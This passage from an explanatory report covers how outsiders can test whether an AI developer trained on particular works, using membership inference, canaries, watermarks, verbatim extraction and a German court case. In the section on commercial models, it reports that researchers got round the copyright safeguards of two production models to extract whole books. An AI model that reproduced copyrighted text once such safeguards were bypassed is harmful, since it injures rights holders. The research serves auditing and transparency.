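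Researchers often describe a test's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text that wasn't in it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Hallinan and colleagues compared Wikipedia articles written before 2017, which developers had probably used, with articles from after March 2024, and their test reached an AUC of 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. When they made the comparison harder by using old and recently edited versions of the same articles, the AUC fell to 0.57 and 0.55 respectively.

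The researchers concluded that OpenAI's newer models resist such tests better than its older ones. But GPT-4o resisted them only in the harder comparison, so much of the tests' earlier success probably came from differences between old and new articles.

### How much one exposure leaves behind

To find out how well the strongest tests could work, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. They applied LiRA with 128 reference models for each attack, and they knew the data and the training procedure exactly, which no author testing for their own work would. When they trained the target models in the ordinary way, with one pass through the data, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights,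 and the largest model's was only 0.553. Using 256 reference models instead of 128 hardly helped.

LiRA was also often wrong about the texts it rated most likely to be in the training data. In one experiment, where half of the candidate texts were in the data, 287 of the 1,000 it rated highest were not. The test worked considerably better when the model had trained on the data repeatedly. After ten passes, the AUC for a model with 140 million weights rose to 0.797.

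*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) used a setup closer to how developers train models today. The researchers worked with OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data and the order in which the model processed it. They made 7,814 pairs of documents of similar type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the institute's training run, inserting the chosen documents and leaving out the others. The model from the institute's original run was an almost perfect reference model, because its training data was identical except for the replaced passages.

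Training lowered the loss on documents that were new to the model and inserted once by an average of 0.0221 more than on their partners, which is equivalent to making each token about 2 per cent more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85 per cent of pairs, so training clearly leaves a trace. However, the gain varied so much between documents that the test could rarely tell whether a particular one had been used. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it detected 3.8 per cent of the used documents, and a refined score that allows for the noise in each document detected 8.8 per cent. Without a reference model, no score detected more than 1.6 per cent.

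The results depended heavily on the type of document. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type, the test caught 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. For papers, scoring more text raised the AUC up to about 4,000 tokens but made almost no difference after that. The novelist therefore can't count on her book's 100,000 tokens to make up for a weak signal.

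The number of copies matters more. The test detected 6 per cent of papers inserted once, 14 per cent of those inserted twice, 41 per cent at four copies and 79 per cent at eight, although the last figures are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs. So a bestseller that appears on dozens of pirate sites is much easier to detect than an obscure novel in a single collection, unless the developer removed the duplicates. Later training also weakens the effect. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end, but the post-training that turns a model into an assistant preserved 89 per cent of the average effect.

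The tests do better on data from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised dataset, often in several passes. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) used a reference model to detect 19.8 per cent of the fine-tuning texts from one dataset, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. A developer's false "No" about training on customers' chats may therefore be easier to expose than a book omitted from its disclosure, if it used the chats for fine-tuning in several passes.

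### Most of the flagged books are innocent

In the first section's example, a publisher tests 10,000 books, of which the developer used 100, and the test catches half of those 100. A catch rate of 10 per cent is more realistic. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the publisher would then get 10 true hits and 99 false ones, so more than nine out of ten accusations would be wrong.

A stricter threshold does not fix the test, because it removes true hits faster than false ones. When Banaei and colleagues lowered the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent, their simpler score detected only 0.19 per cent of the used documents. The publisher would expect ten false hits and probably no true ones. The refined score detected 2.94 per cent, which would give the publisher about three true hits.

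A hit is more reliable when other evidence already suggests that the developer used many of the publisher's books. If the publisher had reason to think that Fennick used half of its books, for example because a former employee said so, the same test (10 per cent caught, 1 per cent false positives) would produce 500 true hits and 50 false ones, so 91 per cent of hits would be correct. A membership test is therefore better for supporting an existing suspicion than for searching a catalogue.

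### The argument that such tests cannot be proof

These calculations take the false positive rate as given. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that for a commercial model nobody can know it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To convince a judge that Fennick used a book, the accuser has to show that the test has a low false positive rate.
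2. The rate that matters concerns one particular book. Imagine that Fennick trained its model again and again on everything it really used except this book. The false positive rate is the share of those models that the test would flag anyway.
3. Outsiders can't produce these models. They don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and even if they did, each model would cost about as much as the original.
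4. The usual substitute is to run the test on other books that Fennick certainly did not use and count how many it flags. That gives the error rate for other books under one model, which is a different quantity.

From this they conclude that the accuser can't state the false positive rate and so has no proof.

An extreme case illustrates the fourth step. Suppose that, because of chance in training, half of all models trained without a certain book would have a loss of 0 on it and the other half a loss of 1. Suppose also that every other unused book always has a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would never flag the other books, so its measured false positive rate would be zero, even though the true rate for the first book is 50 per cent.

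Some researchers have proposed testing whether a model assigns a higher probability to a published text than to versions the author never published, such as earlier drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and might equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its data but keeps the encyclopaedia articles, reviews and fan pages. Its model will still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", so the test will wrongly indicate that the developer trained on the books. Publishing a book changes what other people write, and training on their writing can raise the probability of the published version.

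The third step is weaker for open models. Banaei and colleagues also tried a reference model that the Allen Institute had trained on the same data in a different order. With it, their advantage over chance was 92 per cent of what it was with the almost perfect reference. But they had the institute's exact mixture of data, which neither the EU nor California requires developers to disclose. If a developer did disclose it, outsiders would have little left to test.

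The reference models also showed how easily training on similar works can be mistaken for training on the work itself. Scientific papers made up most of the inserted text, and the loss fell by 0.0421 even on papers that the researchers had not inserted. Inserting a paper lowered its loss by only another 0.0232. If the novelist's reference model came from a developer that used fewer novels than Fennick, she might get a high score merely because Fennick trained on other people's novels.

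### When the unused texts are newer

For a comparison, an outsider needs texts that the developer certainly did not use. Texts published after the developer stopped collecting data qualify, and the summary gives that date. But a novel from 2019 and a novel from 2026 differ in many ways that have nothing to do with Fennick. For example, the later one may mention recent events or products.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how much this matters. They took eight collections of used and unused texts or images on which other researchers had tested their attacks, and tried to tell the two groups apart without consulting any model. They used simple methods, such as looking for dates or counting words. On all eight collections they did better than the best published attack. Here are four of them:

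| Used texts | Unused texts | Measure | Best attack on a model | Without any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, before 2017 | Wikipedia, from 2023 | caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Passages from older books | Passages from books published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.88 | 0.914 |
| All scientific papers up to February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
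| Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For the third row, they guessed that a paper had been used if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This caught 10.6 per cent of the used papers with no false positives. Even when the used and unused papers were only a month apart, they differed, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and papers from that month were much more likely to mention it. Hallinan and colleagues' output-only test did barely better than the word counting in the second row. Its best result was an AUC of 0.93, for one version of GPT-3.5 on the same collection of books.

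Scores on these collections are therefore no evidence that the attacks detect training, although the attacks may still do so. Comparing only texts from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces the problem, but the test then works only for recent texts. The test is also valid only if the cut-off date is accurate and the developer was still collecting from that source in the final weeks before it.

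Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, estimate how well a text's features alone predict whether it was used in training, then subtract that advantage from a test's apparent success at identifying training texts. This gives a more accurate measure of how much a model leaks about its training data overall. But the method requires some texts that the developer is known to have used, and it doesn't show whether a particular author's book was in the training data.

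### Planting a random string

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as sound: planted random strings, watermarks, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word, which would hardly happen by chance. The random string, called a canary, is the simplest example of how to get a known false positive rate without training any models. An author could proceed like this:

1. Before publishing a text, she generates 1,000 random strings of the same form, such as "vR8xJ4tG-603d".
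2. She draws one of them by lot and hides it in the text, for instance in a part of a web page's code that browsers don't display. She keeps the other 999 to herself.
3. When the developer releases a model, she computes its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.

If the developer did not train on her text, the string she drew at random is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. This probability of getting such a strong result by luck is the p-value, here 0.001. If she accuses the developer whenever her string is among the top *k* of *N*, her false positive rate is at most *k/N*. She could lower that rate by starting with more strings.

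The calculation works for any model because the randomness comes from the author's draw. In the earlier example, a model could have an unusually low loss on one book by accident, and nobody could say how often that would happen. Here, a model may have an unusually low loss on one of the 1,000 strings by accident, but this would produce a false positive only if the author had happened to draw that string.

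The calculation requires that she really drew the string at random and that publishing it did not influence any other text. She would do well to deposit all 1,000 strings and the result of the draw with a notary in advance, since a developer could otherwise suspect her of picking the top-ranked string afterwards. A meaningless string easily meets the second requirement because nobody writes other texts based on it. A publisher that tests thousands of books also has to allow for chance. If 10,000 books, each with its own 1,000 strings, were not used in training, the published string would still rank first for about ten of them.

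Canaries work only if the author plants the string before the developer collects the text, so they are no use for books already in circulation. A developer can also filter out strings that look meaningless. One occurrence may affect the model too little for the string to rank first, and then the author learns nothing. She could repeat it on every page of her website, but that would make it easier for a filter to find. She also needs token probabilities to do the ranking.

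Copyright traps use the same idea. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues proposed in 2024 that authors hide made-up text in their work and later test whether a model has memorised it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the original proposal did not include the ranking step and so did not establish a false positive rate. An author who draws her trap at random from a list of equally plausible ones can add that step.

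A watermark spreads the random choice over a whole text. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens (words or parts of words), and has a language model write or reword the text with a slight preference for green ones. A model trained on enough of this text learns the preference. The owner then has the suspect model write something and counts the green tokens. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage contains 28 green tokens where about 9 would be expected, and the probability of that happening by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

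Zhang and colleagues cite research in which watermarks were detectable when they covered as little as 5 per cent of the training text. That is far more than one author could supply, since 5 per cent of Fennick's 8 trillion tokens would be 400 billion, four times the entire pirated collection. Few novelists would let a language model reword their prose to add a watermark anyway. Watermarks are more useful to an AI company, because if a rival fine-tunes a model on the company's output, that output may easily make up more than 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data.

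### Random strings that are already there

Many texts already contain random strings that nobody planted as a test. Programmers' forums and code repositories contain many file fingerprints (long strings that a standard formula computes from a file's contents), shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses these strings as canaries. Because the format of such a string is known, an outsider can generate any number of alternatives that could just as well have been the real one.

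The researchers tested this method on Pythia and OLMo, models whose training data is public. For each dataset, they took 100 real identifiers and generated 127 alternatives to each one. They combined several membership scores into one and used it to rank each real identifier among its alternatives. If the developer did not use the dataset, the ranks of the real identifiers should be evenly spread, and a standard statistical test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

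The method gave a p-value below 0.01 for every dataset the developers had used. For the datasets they had not used, the p-values ranged from 0.066 to 0.96, so there were no false positives. This is encouraging, but a test with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would usually pass all seven of these comparisons. The argument about random draws is a better reason to trust the rate.

That reasoning depends on the alternatives matching the real strings exactly in format. When the researchers deliberately generated alternatives in a different format, they got false positives. For instance, if the real fingerprints were in lower case and the alternatives in capitals, the model could assign the real ones a higher probability merely because lower case is more common.

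The method also works only if the text contains such strings. A site where programmers post questions may contain thousands of them, while a novel normally contains none, so the method would help the site's owner more than the novelist. And some identifiers, such as the fingerprint of a popular program, may be on hundreds of websites, so a hit on one would not show that the developer used any particular site.

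### Pooling weak evidence from many works

The refined watermark count and the identifier test both combine many weak signals. A publisher can do the same with ordinary books by testing whether a developer used its catalogue rather than a particular title. Researchers call this dataset inference.

Banaei and colleagues' experiment shows why averaging over many pairs works. The gain from training, compared with the matched partner, averaged 0.0221 with a standard deviation of 0.0309 between pairs, so for a single pair the signal is smaller than the noise. Averaging 13 pairs reduces the noise by a factor of √13 to about 0.0086, which makes the signal more than two and a half times as large as the noise. With 13 pairs, a test with a false positive rate of 5 per cent therefore had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the collection had been used. The researchers needed 87 pairs when the reference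 was an earlier checkpoint of the same model, which an outsider is more likely to have.

However, testing a larger collection doesn't fix a bad comparison. The researchers compared 13 scientific papers that they had not added to the training data with unused StackExchange posts. In more than 99.9 per cent of trials, the test wrongly indicated that the papers had been used. The model had improved on scientific papers in general, so testing more of them would only have made the wrong result more certain.

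In November 2026, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, set out a procedure that handles single works, whole collections, and the question of which works in a collection to name. It has the following steps:

1. Cut each work into chunks and compute several membership scores for each chunk. Combine them into one score, using weights learned from some works whose status is known.
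2. Compare each chunk with chunks from works that the developer did not use, which gives a p-value for the chunk.
3. Combine the chunks' p-values in a way that lets a few strong ones dominate. The formula converts a p-value of 0.5 to zero and one of 0.001 to about 318, then averages. A work with one striking chunk and seven unremarkable ones thus still gets a high score.
4. Rank the work's score among those of *n* other unused works. If *r* of them score at least as high, the p-value for the work is (1 + *r*)/(*n* + 1).
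5. For the collection, test whether its scores as a whole are distributed differently from those of the unused works.
6. To name individual works, use a standard correction for multiple tests (the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure) that limits the expected share of wrong names to a chosen level, here 10 per cent.

The researchers tried this on three kinds of text, with these results when half of the works in a collection had been used:

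| Text | Training stage | Single works caught at 1% false positives | Collections flagged | Used works correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | pre-training | 15.6% | about 75% of collections of 30, all of those of 100 | under 10% |
| Synthetic educational text | fine-tuning, ten passes | 15.2% | 97–100% | under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | fine-tuning, two passes | 53.5% | 100% | about 75% |

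So a scientific publisher could be nearly certain that a developer had used part of its archive and still be unable to name more than a few of the papers the developer used.

The procedure guarantees its error rates only if a suspect work that the developer didn't use would look just like one of the comparison works, a condition called "exchangeability". This partly answers Zhang and colleagues, because the publisher no longer has to train models without its books. But it has to find other books that are similar in every relevant way and that the developer certainly did not use. A slight mismatch makes the guaranteed error rates slightly worse. When the researchers put too many long answers in the comparison group for the medical data, the share of identifications that were wrong rose above the promised 10 per cent in collections where few records had been used.

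For books the condition is hard to meet. In the researchers' own experiment, the used books date from 2021 or earlier and the unused ones from 2023, the difference that Das and colleagues warn about. To name a single title out of 10,000 at the 10 per cent level, the publisher would also need a p-value of 0.00001 or lower, which takes at least 99,999 unused novels in step 4. And to learn the weights in step 1, it would need a few works whose status is known for certain. The researchers suggest that the developer might supply these, but a developer accused of hiding its data has little reason to.

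### What a hit or a miss means for the summary

A hit is evidence that the text, or something very close to it, was in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that repetition and near-duplicates make it unclear what "in the training data" means, since a text the developer never used may overlap heavily with one that it did. The novelist should therefore test chapters that reviewers and fans have not quoted.

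Even a convincing hit doesn't show how Fennick got the book. If Fennick had no license for it, the hit would refute a claim that all the books were licensed or out of copyright, but not a claim that Fennick had excluded known pirated collections. Fennick could also deny the result or forge a record of a training run without the book.

Canaries can sometimes narrow down the source. If a newspaper hides one random string in its website articles and a different one in the feed it sells to subscribers, a hit on the second string shows that the developer's copy came from the feed, directly or through somebody who republished it. A researcher could also test whether books in the pirated collection score higher than similar books outside it. But pirates tend to copy popular books, which people also quote and discuss more, so she would have to match the two groups for popularity as well.

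If a membership test does not flag the novelist's book, she learns almost nothing about whether Fennick used it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it did, and the test catches 10 per cent of used books and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. A negative result lowers that probability only to about 48 per cent. A developer therefore cannot cite a negative result as confirmation that its summary of training data is complete.

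## Getting a model to reproduce its training data

If Fennick's model wrote out four pages of the novelist's book after she typed the first sentence, she would have much better evidence that it was trained on the book than a slightly low loss provides. Researchers use the term "extraction" for getting a model to output passages of its training data word for word.

### How researchers measure extraction

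In the usual test, the tester splits a 100-token passage from the work into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. The tester gives the model the prefix, lets it continue for 50 tokens, and counts the passage as extracted if the continuation matches the suffix exactly.

Because a model normally picks its tokens partly at random, the same prefix can lead to the right suffix on one attempt and something else on the next. Newer studies therefore calculate how often the model would get it right:

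p = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_50

where p_1 is the probability that the model gives the first token of the suffix after the prefix, p_2 the probability of the second token after the prefix and the first, and so on. With the weights, the tester can read off all 50 probabilities without generating any text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1 per cent, or one success in a thousand attempts. This is a demanding threshold, because the model has to give the correct token an average probability of about 87 per cent, 50 times in a row. In terms of loss, the average over the suffix must be about 0.14 or lower. The novel in the previous section had a loss of about 2.5.

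Memorisation is a broader term than extraction. A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode it in some form, whether or not anyone can extract it.

### Why a 50-token match is hardly ever chance

Suppose a developer did not train its model on a novel, and the model has an average loss of 2.5 per token on the text. It then gives the correct token a probability of about 8 per cent on average (e^−2.5). The probability that it generates a particular 50-token passage is e^−125, or about 1 in 10⁵⁴. If an outsider tried each of the 2,000 such passages in a 100,000-token novel a million times, the chance of even one accidental match would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵.

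This estimate is too low for clichés, which are far more probable than an average sentence. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore ran their test on a 2025 novel, too recent to be in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most predictable of about 62,000 overlapping passages had a probability of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶), which is 13 orders of magnitude below the 0.1 per cent threshold.

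Short matches are much weaker evidence than long ones that a model was trained on a text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. When the model had to reproduce only 10 tokens, it completed 7.5 per cent of the used passages and about 1.8 per cent of the unused ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions would have happened without any training on the text. When it had to reproduce 50 tokens, it completed 0.74 per cent of the used passages and a single supposedly unused one, which turned out to have been in the training data.

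The prompt can also supply the text. A chatbot will repeat any sentence a user asks it to repeat, whether or not its developer trained on that sentence. The paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) may have had a subtler version of this problem when it reported that modified versions of leading models could reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects to the method behind that figure. For each excerpt, the paper's researchers gave the model a detailed plot summary, collected 100 attempts, and counted every run of five words that matched anywhere in the book. A book of 300 excerpts would produce 30,000 attempts, about 100 times as much text as the book. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could easily turn up by accident in that much text.

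Cooper also helped produce most of the other measurements in this section, so he is not neutral. But the paper did not report the same test on books that the developers had not used, and without that nobody can tell how much of the 85–90 per cent is coincidence. Cooper accepts that the longest matches in the paper, some of them hundreds of words long, are genuine extraction. He published his criticism because people preparing copyright lawsuits had told him they wanted to cite the headline figure.

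### Why models memorise famous texts

Banaei and colleagues found that a single exposure lowered the loss by about 0.02 per token, which makes a 50-token passage only about three times as probable. The passage would have to become 10⁵¹ times as probable to get from 1 in 10⁵⁴ to 1 in 1,000. A developer can therefore train on an ordinary page once without making it nearly probable enough to extract.

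Repetition helps to close this gap, and text from a famous novel is repeated in quotations as well as in whole copies. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that the seven largest models in their main comparison, which came from several companies, had all memorised the same passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. These passages contain famous quotations that appear on many websites.

A model can sometimes reproduce text that appeared in only one training document. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages from the training data of OpenAI's GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses, and reported that each was in just one document. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. The longest word-for-word passage was slightly over 4,000 characters.

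### Books in models with published weights

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train Llama. They drew 100 of the books at random and chose the others by hand, including popular titles and works by authors who had sued Meta. In each book, they tested 100-token passages starting at every tenth character. They calculated the book's coverage, the share of its characters that lie in at least one suffix with a probability above some threshold.

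Most models had memorised little of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, had memorised less than 2 per cent of most of the 200 books, and the researchers could extract only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3. But the same model had memorised George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost completely. Given only the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D", it wrote out the whole Harry Potter book nearly word for word.

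The developers of all three models in this table trained on Books3, which contains both books:

| Model | Harry Potter, coverage at p ≥ 1% | Harry Potter, coverage at p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, coverage at p ≥ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta, wrote the novel *Sandman Slim*. Although the book was in Meta's training data, extraction alone would have given him almost no evidence of it.

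Someone with the weights and a good comparison can use a much lower threshold than 0.1 per cent. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired each of four books from Books3 with a newer book by the same author, published after Meta stopped collecting data for Llama 3.1. They removed quotations from earlier works, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a recent *Hunger Games* novel, then used the highest probability of any remaining passage in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one passage of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, exceeded the threshold, so even this test can miss a book that the developer used.

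In practice, nobody could extract most of this text by prompting the model. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, a tester sending a thousand prompts a second would need almost seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Allowing 100,000 attempts per passage, the researchers estimated that 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word. The method is promising for outsiders with access to the weights, but each threshold depends on a single newer book by the same author, which a dead author cannot supply. The researchers also do not claim a known false positive rate.

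### Books in commercial models

Developers of commercial models add safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025 on 13 books long available in pirated collections. They gave each model a few words from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so directly, but the researchers first had to get round the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The researchers counted only nearly exact passages with at least 100 matching words, whereas the usual minimum is about 37.

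For the first Harry Potter book, they obtained:

| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers also got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce more than 94 per cent of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised well. They could not extract *The Duchess War*, a historical romance, from any of the four models, nor a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the developers to have used it. An outsider who saw only these two failures could not have told which book was too new to be in the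 data.

The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and mostly report the best run. All four models are more than a year old, so these percentages are a poor guide to what current models would output.

### Can a model complete a text that its developer never used?

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected the 50-token sequences whose second half it could complete from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete up to 40 per cent of them.

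This problem for extraction as evidence is less serious than it looks, because the researchers found near-duplicates in the data for every surviving sequence they looked up. The filter had missed them because of small differences. When the researchers also deleted any passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, only about 1 per cent of the sequences survived, and these were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model independently composing the same creative text. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a model with 1 billion weights, many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate.

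For a novel, the experiment therefore weakens the claim that an exact file was in the data, but hardly affects the claim that the developer trained on the text in some form. The completions were also only 25 tokens long, half the usual length. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues add that near-copies of the sequences Liu's team treated as unused were still in the data, so models that still completed those sequences were not really completing unused text.

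Liu and colleagues' second experiment is more worrying. They took texts too recent for the models' developers to have used and made up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, for example by replacing many of the tokens with random ones. After a little further training on the garbled versions alone, some models could write out the original word for word. A dishonest developer could train a model on garbled versions of a pirated novel, then show an inspector a dataset in which a search for the novel's sentences finds nothing. An outsider who extracted the novel from the model would still be right that the developer had used it, since making the garbled versions requires the original.

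### Quotations and copies on other sites

A passage from a book may also have reached the training data through other sources. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues demonstrated this with Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books. They could extract text from four small areas of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These areas contained widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Someone who tested only those pages might have accused Microsoft of training on the book.

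Testing the whole book can show whether a model trained on the book itself or only on quotations from it. Quotations produce a few isolated matches, usually at the same places in many models, whereas Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce *1984* from beginning to end. If an author extracts passages that aren't quoted elsewhere from twenty different chapters, the developer must have used all or most of the book.

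But she still would not know which copy the model used. In Llama's version of Harry Potter, a character says "Mom" where the Books3 copy has "Mum". Meta trained on Books3, but the American spelling suggests that the model learned the book at least partly from other copies.

### When a model does not produce the text

A model may fail to recite a book because its weights don't encode the text or because the developer has blocked the output. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to documentation about its safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first Harry Potter chapter. When the researchers tried more intensively, they recovered more text, so the model had memorised passages that it had refused to reproduce.

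Output filters complicate comparisons between versions of a model. If an outsider extracts a book from one version and fails with the next, the developer may have removed the book from its training data, or may only have improved the filter. Outsiders who have the weights don't face this problem.

Even without any filter, most training data is not extractable. Researchers found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 12.5 per cent of *Beloved* when they used 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80 per cent when they used 800-token prefixes. For this and other books, the gains then levelled off, and some passages still could not be extracted. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a failed extraction doesn't show that a model has not memorised the text. It is even weaker evidence that the developer did not use the text.

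### GEMA v OpenAI

A German court has accepted extraction as proof of memorisation. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. According to Förster (2026), the songs included Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and the Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei", and a user could get identical or nearly identical lyrics by asking a question as simple as what a song's words were.

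On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court largely upheld GEMA's claims. According to an editor's headnote to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish that a model has memorised a work by comparing the original with the model's output from a simple prompt. PwC's summary reports that the judges ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex, which is the same argument as the calculation above, without the numbers. The judges also held that memorising the lyrics in the model is itself a reproduction under copyright law.

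The judgment does not settle what happens when a developer denies having used a work. Klos (2025) reported in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* that both sides agreed OpenAI had trained on the lyrics and argued about whether the models had memorised them. The reasoning about chance would apply just as well if a developer denied using a work, but GEMA did not need it to show that OpenAI had used the lyrics. In two American cases about books, against Anthropic and Meta, the judges noted that the authors had not shown that the models could output substantial copies of their works.

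OpenAI appealed, and the case tracker *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In July 2026, the lower court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges heard some of the research on extraction, compared the model to a compressed music file, and contradicted a British court's ruling in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. The courts disagree about whether a model that has memorised a work is legally a copy of it, but an outsider checking a summary only has to show that the developer used the work.

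### How many of Fennick's books might show

If Fennick's model memorised as much as Llama 3.1 70B, about 0.6 per cent of the pirated collection would be extractable, or 600 million of its 100 billion tokens. That is enough to fill 6,000 complete books or a tenth of each of 60,000 books. The real number would probably be lower. Llama 3.1 70B memorised more than the other models in the study, and Fennick's collection is five times the size of Books3, so it probably contains more obscure titles. Some of the extractable text would also be copyright notices and famous quotations. If Fennick offers its model only as a filtered chatbot, outsiders might get long passages from a few dozen bestsellers and nothing from the rest.

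The novelist's book exists in one pirated collection and few people quote it, so she will almost certainly fail. A publisher with a bestseller in the same collection might succeed. Suppose it extracts long passages from all over an unlicensed novel. This is what that would do to the answers Fennick might have given in its summary:

| Fennick's answer | Does the extraction refute it? |
|---|---|
| "All books in the training data are licensed or out of copyright" | Yes, if nobody who held the rights licensed the novel |
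| "Other public datasets consist of reference works and source code" | No, because Fennick's crawler may have copied the novel, or Fennick may have bought it |
| "We excluded known collections of pirated books" | No, because the text may have come from another copy |
| "Large public datasets: Common Crawl" | No, because the extraction does not show how many tokens any collection contributed |

The publisher could also look for scanning errors. Pirates often scan printed books, and the software that turns the scans into text misreads some words, reading "modern" as "modem", for example. If Fennick's model reproduced a dozen errors that occur only in the pirated file, the publisher would have good evidence that Fennick used that file or a copy of it. This method works worst for the books that are easiest to extract, because a model trained on fifty copies of a bestseller will most likely output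 the wording that most of them share instead of the pirate's errors.

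## Estimating which sources a model was trained on and in what proportions

Fennick's pirated books make up 1.25 per cent of its training data, or 100 billion of 8 trillion tokens. Tests for particular works would detect a few bestsellers at most. An outsider could instead estimate what share of the whole dataset each type of source makes up, and check whether books make up a larger share than Fennick has explained.

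The EU form asks for the types of content in the training data, not their percentages. For text, the European Commission suggests categories such as fiction, scientific text, press publications and source code. An estimate of the mix can therefore refute a summary only if the developer volunteered a figure or denied using a type of text that made up a large part of the data.

### Reading the tokenizer's merge list

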